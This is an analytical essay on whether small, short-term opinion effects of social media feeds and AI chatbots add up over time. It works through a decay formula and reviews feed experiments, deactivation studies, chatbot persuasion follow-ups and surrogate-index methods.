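Let e be the shift in opinion that one period of exposure adds, and let r be the share of any earlier shift that survives from one period to the next. After one period the shift is e. After two it is e + re, and after three it is e + re + r²e. The total stops growing once the amount that fades in each period equals the amount that new exposure adds. If T is that total, then T = rT + e, so

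T = e / (1 − r)

The table sets e at 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.9 points on a 100-point question whose answers have a standard deviation of 30.

| Share surviving each period (r) | Left one period after a single exposure | Total after 20 periods of exposure | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.0285 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.0297 | 0.55 | 3.0 |

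On the 100-point question, the eventual total is about 2 points if half the shift survives each period and 18 points if 95% does. Researchers who measured opinion right after the first period would find 0.03 in every row.

In principle, researchers could find r by following up one period later and dividing the later effect by the earlier one. But even in the large social media experiments described below, the standard error was at least 0.01, so researchers could hardly tell 0.015 from 0.0285. They could not tell 0.0285 from 0.0297, although the eventual totals differ by a factor of five. Keeping people exposed for longer works much better, because after 20 periods the first and third rows are 0.06 and 0.38, which researchers could easily tell apart with an experiment of the same size.

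The formula assumes that every period adds the same amount, but people who have already used AI a lot may respond less to more of it. It also assumes that a constant share fades each period, but an effect might lose most of its size in the first week and then hold steady. Finally, it describes only one person's exposure, so it leaves out any influence that people pass on to each other.

### Meta's election experiments

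The fullest precedent is a set of experiments that academics and Meta researchers ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Three changed what people saw in their feeds. One showed posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm, one removed reshared posts, and one cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

*Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* reports the last of these experiments, which had 23,377 users. They saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but there was no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that in all three experiments, three months of altered feeds changed what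 people saw and how much they used the platforms but did not notably change what they thought. A fourth experiment removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports no detectable effects on political knowledge or polarization among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

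These null results rule out large immediate effects but not small ones. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, Eckles (2023), a former Facebook employee, had guessed beforehand that the effects on survey answers would be 0.02 standard deviations or less and hard for the experiments to detect. For the reduction in like-minded sources, one confidence interval ran from −0.031 to 0.013, which includes both zero and his guess of −0.02. He underestimated the effect on behavior, expecting the chronological feed to reduce time on Facebook by 8% when the actual reduction was 21%. He suspects a loop that took months to develop, in which people who log in less also post less, get fewer likes and comments, and so log in even less.

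#### Leaving the platforms altogether

In a fifth experiment, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to deactivate them for one week. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform.

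Deactivation had no significant effect on polarization. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the Facebook effect were real, five weeks without Facebook would have undone about a year and a half of that growth. On policy issues, the researchers ruled out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

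Allcott and colleagues' most striking estimate was that leaving Facebook lowered the average vote score by 0.026, where a vote for Trump counted as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this a 2.6% shift, but it could mean either that 2.6% of Trump's voters stayed home or that 1.3% of them switched to Biden. Trump's share of the two-party vote in the sample fell by an estimated 1.16 percentage points. The 0.026 estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance (its adjusted value was 0.076, and they required less than 0.05). It also looks large, because the experiment's effect on how favorably people saw Trump would predict a change of only about 0.008.

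#### What the researchers concluded

Allcott and colleagues conclude that if Facebook contributes to polarization, the effect "is either small or accumulates over a longer period than 5 wk." The formula can't distinguish between these two possibilities from one measurement. They add that they could estimate only the effect of individuals leaving. Removing a platform for everyone could have "general equilibrium" effects, for example by changing how people get information and what news outlets cover.

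Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, was less cautious in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. He presented the first four papers as adding to research that finds little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. This is defensible as a description of the evidence, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the features are harmless, which three months of altered feeds can't establish. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger, a political scientist who admires the experiments, asks what they teach anyone if their own authors say that they can't show effects on society. That seems too harsh. The experiments made it much harder to believe that a few weeks with a different feed would calm partisans down, which was a reasonable belief beforehand.

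One explanation for the null results is that political views are deeply entrenched. "Attitudes are very sticky," Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. But small effects on sticky attitudes can still add up, because stickiness affects both parts of the formula. An attitude that is hard to move has a small e, but it probably also stays where it has been pushed, which means a large r. An attitude that moves by 0.3 in each period and keeps half of the shift ends up in the same place as one that moves by 0.03 and keeps 95%.

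### From a few weeks to forty years

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, tries to estimate the long-run effect from the feed experiments. He compares their measured effect on affective polarization, less than 0.03 standard deviations, with its growth of 1.1 standard deviations over the last 40 years. The experiments reduced each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for, by his count, a month and a half. They didn't reduce the exposure of participants' friends and family, and they took place after Facebook had already cut back on partisan content. Allowing for all this, he guesses that the effect of social media on the whole country is 10 or 20 times the measured one.

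Much of that multiple doesn't depend on accumulation. If influence is proportional to exposure, removing all the political content instead of 15% of it would multiply the effect by nearly seven. Influence through friends and many years of use would then only need to contribute a further factor of 1.5 to 3.

Multiplying 0.03 by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 or 0.6, which is about a quarter or a little over half of the growth in polarization. Cunningham also writes that the experiments are consistent with social media having caused all of it, but that would take a multiple of about 37, which is higher than his own rough figures of 10 or 20.

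He also doubts, for reasons unrelated to the experiments, that social media caused most of the growth. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the rise since 2014 was among people without internet access. Partisan argument also spreads through cable television and talk radio, and other countries with social media haven't polarized in the same way. Researchers could ask similar questions about AI. If opinion on an AI question were moving no faster among people with high exposure to AI than among people with little, or had been moving at the same pace before 2022, a large accumulated effect would be unlikely, even if the arithmetic allowed for one.

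#### A six-month test

A longer experiment offers more direct evidence. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five alternative rankings, with changes such as favoring posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding news from reliable outlets. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in people's warmth toward the two parties by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

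An earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues changed people's X feeds for only ten days and narrowed the gap by 2.1 degrees. If every ten days of exposure added another 2.1 degrees, and 95% of the accumulated shift lasted through each following ten days, the total after six months would be about 25 degrees. The actual shift was far smaller. Stray and colleagues suspect that their effect had leveled off, since users typically adjust to a new algorithm within about three months.

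This is probably the best evidence against large accumulated effects, but the two experiments are hard to compare. They changed feeds in different ways, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. A ranking that adds a little civility to part of someone's reading may have a much smaller e than one that removes partisan hostility. Stray and colleagues also say they can't estimate what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, since users would share different posts and creators would write different ones.

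### How long chatbots' effects last

*Talk2AI* (2026) points out that research on AI has mostly measured opinions right after a single conversation. In its own study, each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model over four weeks. Researchers can use the data to see whether later conversations still change people's opinions. But the study assigned every participant to one of four models, so it has no comparison group that had no AI conversations.

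Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, in a study comparing AI systems with champion debaters and canvassers. The AI systems moved people by 12.9 points immediately, and about a seventh of that effect, 1.9 points, remained a median of ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

One late follow-up is consistent with very different patterns of fading. The effect may shrink steadily, by about 18% a month. In that case, the total shift in a person who had one such conversation every month would level off at between five and six times the effect of a single conversation. Or most of the effect may vanish within weeks while a seventh stays for good. Monthly conversations would then add up to about 17 times the effect of a single conversation after ten years, and the total would keep growing. A follow-up after one month would help distinguish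 the two patterns, because about 82% of the effect would remain under the first and much less under the second.

Both calculations assume that the hundredth conversation moves people as much as the first. That can't be true of a 13-point effect on a 100-point scale, but it might be roughly true of an effect of a tenth of a point.

#### Effects that hadn't faded after two weeks

Two smaller studies found no fading over two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment on whether reflective conversations with an AI system make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The conversations raised the researchers' measure of humility by 0.187 points relative to the control group, and the effect was still 0.187 after 14 days.

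However, given the margin of error, the change between the two measurements could have been as much as 0.09 in either direction, so the true share that survived could be as low as about half. If half survives each fortnight, repeated conversations can at most double the effect, but if all of it survives, the formula gives no upper limit.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot that tried to shift people's moral judgments with a neutral one, in a sample of about 50. An index of how far people had moved in the persuasive chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but it also rose for the neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two, which measures the persuasive chatbot's influence, therefore grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. With two outliers removed, the later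 difference was barely significant (p = 0.043).

#### Lasting influence or continued use

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed people for longer and in a real setting. Some patients had access to a chatbot around a medical visit, through a link that stopped working after the visit. Access had no detectable effect on how often those patients saw a doctor three to six months later, and no lasting effect on how the doctors practiced, but an effect on the patients' medical testing persisted.

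The researchers give two possible reasons. One conversation may have permanently changed what patients asked their doctors for, or the patients may have kept consulting other AI tools on their own. In the formula, the first corresponds to a large r and the second to adding e again in every period. The difference matters for public input because a developer could reduce the second kind of influence by changing its chatbot today, but could not undo the first. To tell them apart, researchers would need to record how much AI each patient used after the experiment, and even that would help only partly, since patients chose how much to use.

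### An influence that fades within minutes

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found an effect that disappeared almost at once. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Participants wrote advice on three dilemmas and, after each one, filled in a questionnaire about what mattered to them. They had no AI for the first and third dilemmas. Before the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

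The researchers had told the models to help participants think and never to recommend anything or promote any value. Participants who talked to a model still gave more weight to personal goals, relative to social ones, than participants who only read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. All three models shifted participants in much the same direction, and opinions of the models did not predict how much the participants shifted.

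By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. A rough calculation from the reported p-values gives a margin of error of about 0.26 points, so some of the shift could have persisted. The control group had also read AI-written text, so any effect that such text has by itself would not show up in the comparison.

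On these results, r is close to zero for value priorities. The effects of repeated conversations would then not add up, but the formula still gives a total of e for as long as the exposure continues. Someone who consulted a chatbot before every difficult decision would give slightly more weight to personal goals each time, although a survey taken some time after a conversation would show no change in their values. The effect on a public forum would depend on timing. If participants talked to a chatbot just before voting on how AI agents should balance a user's interests against other people's, the shift could influence the result. Organizers could avoid much of that by putting a break or another task between the conversation and the vote.

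Temporary influence also complicates the argument about accumulation, because an immediate measurement here would greatly exaggerate the lasting effect. Critics of short trials often worry about the opposite error, that immediate measurements are too low.

### Why stopping is not the reverse of starting

Researchers who can't wait years for an influence to build up might take AI away from long-time users and see what changes. Under the accumulation formula, this would work as well as giving AI to new users. Suppose each week of use adds 0.03 standard deviations and 95% of the existing shift survives from one week to the next, so long-time users have reached a total of 0.6. After five weeks without AI, their shift would have fallen to 0.46, or 0.14 below that of people who kept using it. New users would gain the same 0.14 in their first five weeks. Either experiment would capture less than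 a quarter of the total, but researchers who knew the weekly survival rate, r, could calculate the rest.

Many influences aren't symmetrical in this way. Hysteresis is a change that doesn't reverse when its cause is removed. In an example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, long-time users of a language app stay fluent after a week without it. Beginners, by contrast, would show a clear effect if they got the app for a few months.

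Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply this to the Facebook deactivation study. Voters had formed their opinions of a sitting president over several years, so there was no reason to expect five weeks off Facebook to undo them, even if Facebook had strongly influenced them. In their view, a result of zero would have been compatible with a large effect, which makes the estimated shift in votes more surprising.

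#### Switching an algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence of such an asymmetry. The experiment involved 4,965 US users of X in the summer of 2023. At that time users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and 76% were on the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, which switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest as they were.

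Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were more likely to find the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had almost no effect (0.02, p = 0.45). About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the weaker effect. Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or affective polarization.

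A possible explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. People who later switched to the chronological feed still saw posts from the accounts they followed, including any the algorithm had led them to. Gauthier and colleagues think this may be why Meta's experiments, which switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

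The comparison is weakened by the fact that people had chosen their original feed. Those who preferred a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than those who accepted the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that traits such as a desire for control could still explain part of it.

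Chatbots could have similar lasting effects. Someone who asks one for good sources on AI policy may subscribe to two newsletters, join an online group and adopt the chatbot's way of dividing up the issue. If researchers then paid that person to avoid chatbots for a month before a forum, the newsletters would keep coming. If the person's opinion stayed the same over that month, this wouldn't show whether the chatbot had no influence or a lasting one.

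For this reason, Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend experiments that add new features or algorithms instead of removing existing ones. An AI developer could follow this advice by testing each new feature on people who have never had it. That would measure the feature's effect from the start, but not the effect of the chatbots those people had been using for years.

### Effects that take years to appear

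Some influences have different short-term and long-term effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smokers who quit. After two weeks they are irritable and have gained weight, so a short trial would suggest that smoking keeps people calm and slim. The health benefits of quitting appear only over much longer periods. An experiment that took chatbots away from regular users could likewise measure their annoyance at first, which might temporarily make them want looser or stricter rules.

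Influence on people who grow up with AI could take even longer to appear. The first teenagers who had ChatGPT throughout secondary school are only now becoming adults, so nobody can yet say how their views will develop. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots never change an adult's mind, but that people who grew up with them rate AI agents 10 points more favorably than earlier generations did. If they replace 2% of adults each year, the average rating rises by 0.2 points a year, or 2 points in a decade. Experiments that randomize adults' access to chatbots would find no effect in any of those years, even though AI caused the whole change.

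Comparing generations wouldn't settle the matter either. Chatbot use isn't the only difference between people born in 2010 and those born in 1990, who also lived through the pandemic at different ages and faced different job markets. Schools that introduced AI tutors at different times might offer a better comparison, provided their pupils didn't all use the same chatbots at home.

#### Predicting the long run from the short run

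Technology companies have a similar problem, because they want to know how a change will affect customers in a year but have to decide within weeks. They can use the surrogate index, a method developed by Athey and colleagues. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes its two steps. Researchers first use observational records to learn how a short-term measure relates to the long-term outcome. They then run a short experiment and apply that relationship to its results.

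For public input, the short-term measure S might be a person's answer just after a forum and the long-term outcome Y their answer five years later. From a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly, researchers would estimate h(s), the average later answer of people who first answered s. The predicted long-term effect is then

average of h(S) in the treatment arm − average of h(S) in the control arm

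Suppose each extra point at the start is associated with 0.4 extra points five years later. If the experiment finds an immediate effect of 2 points, the index predicts an effect of 0.8 points after five years.

The prediction relies on two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through what the short-term measure captures. The second, comparability, is that the relationship in the old records also holds for the people in the experiment.

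Surrogacy is the assumption most likely to fail for AI. Two participants might both answer 60 after the forum. One had no access to the chatbot and forgets about the topic. The other had access, found it useful and now asks a chatbot about politics every day. The index predicts the same future answer for both, although one of them will have hundreds more conversations with a chatbot. The Facebook deactivation study shows that behavior can change without a detectable change in attitudes. After the payments ended, people who had left Facebook still spent 23% less time on it than the control group, although their polarization had not changed significantly.

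Researchers could add habits, such as weekly chatbot use, to the short-term measures. They would then need records that connect those habits with opinions five years later, but ChatGPT is only four years old. Even with such records, comparisons would be doubtful because the models and their uses keep changing. Chou and colleagues give the example of a two-week trial of a coding agent that covers only routine debugging, after which users start to rely on it to move whole codebases. More debugging data would not reveal the agent's effect on those moves, because nobody in the trial attempted one. Similarly, a forum held while people use chatbots mainly to look things up may be a poor guide to opinion once agents manage their money.

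The alternative is to wait and measure the cumulative effect. Chou and colleagues recommend doing this with long-term holdbacks, in which a company withholds a change from some users for an extended period. An AI developer could randomly keep some users on a chatbot that doesn't volunteer opinions about AI policy, and survey them and the other users every few months for two years. The repeated surveys would show directly whether the difference between the groups grew, leveled off or faded. But any influence that both versions shared would still cancel out, and by the end of the two years the developer would probably have replaced both models.
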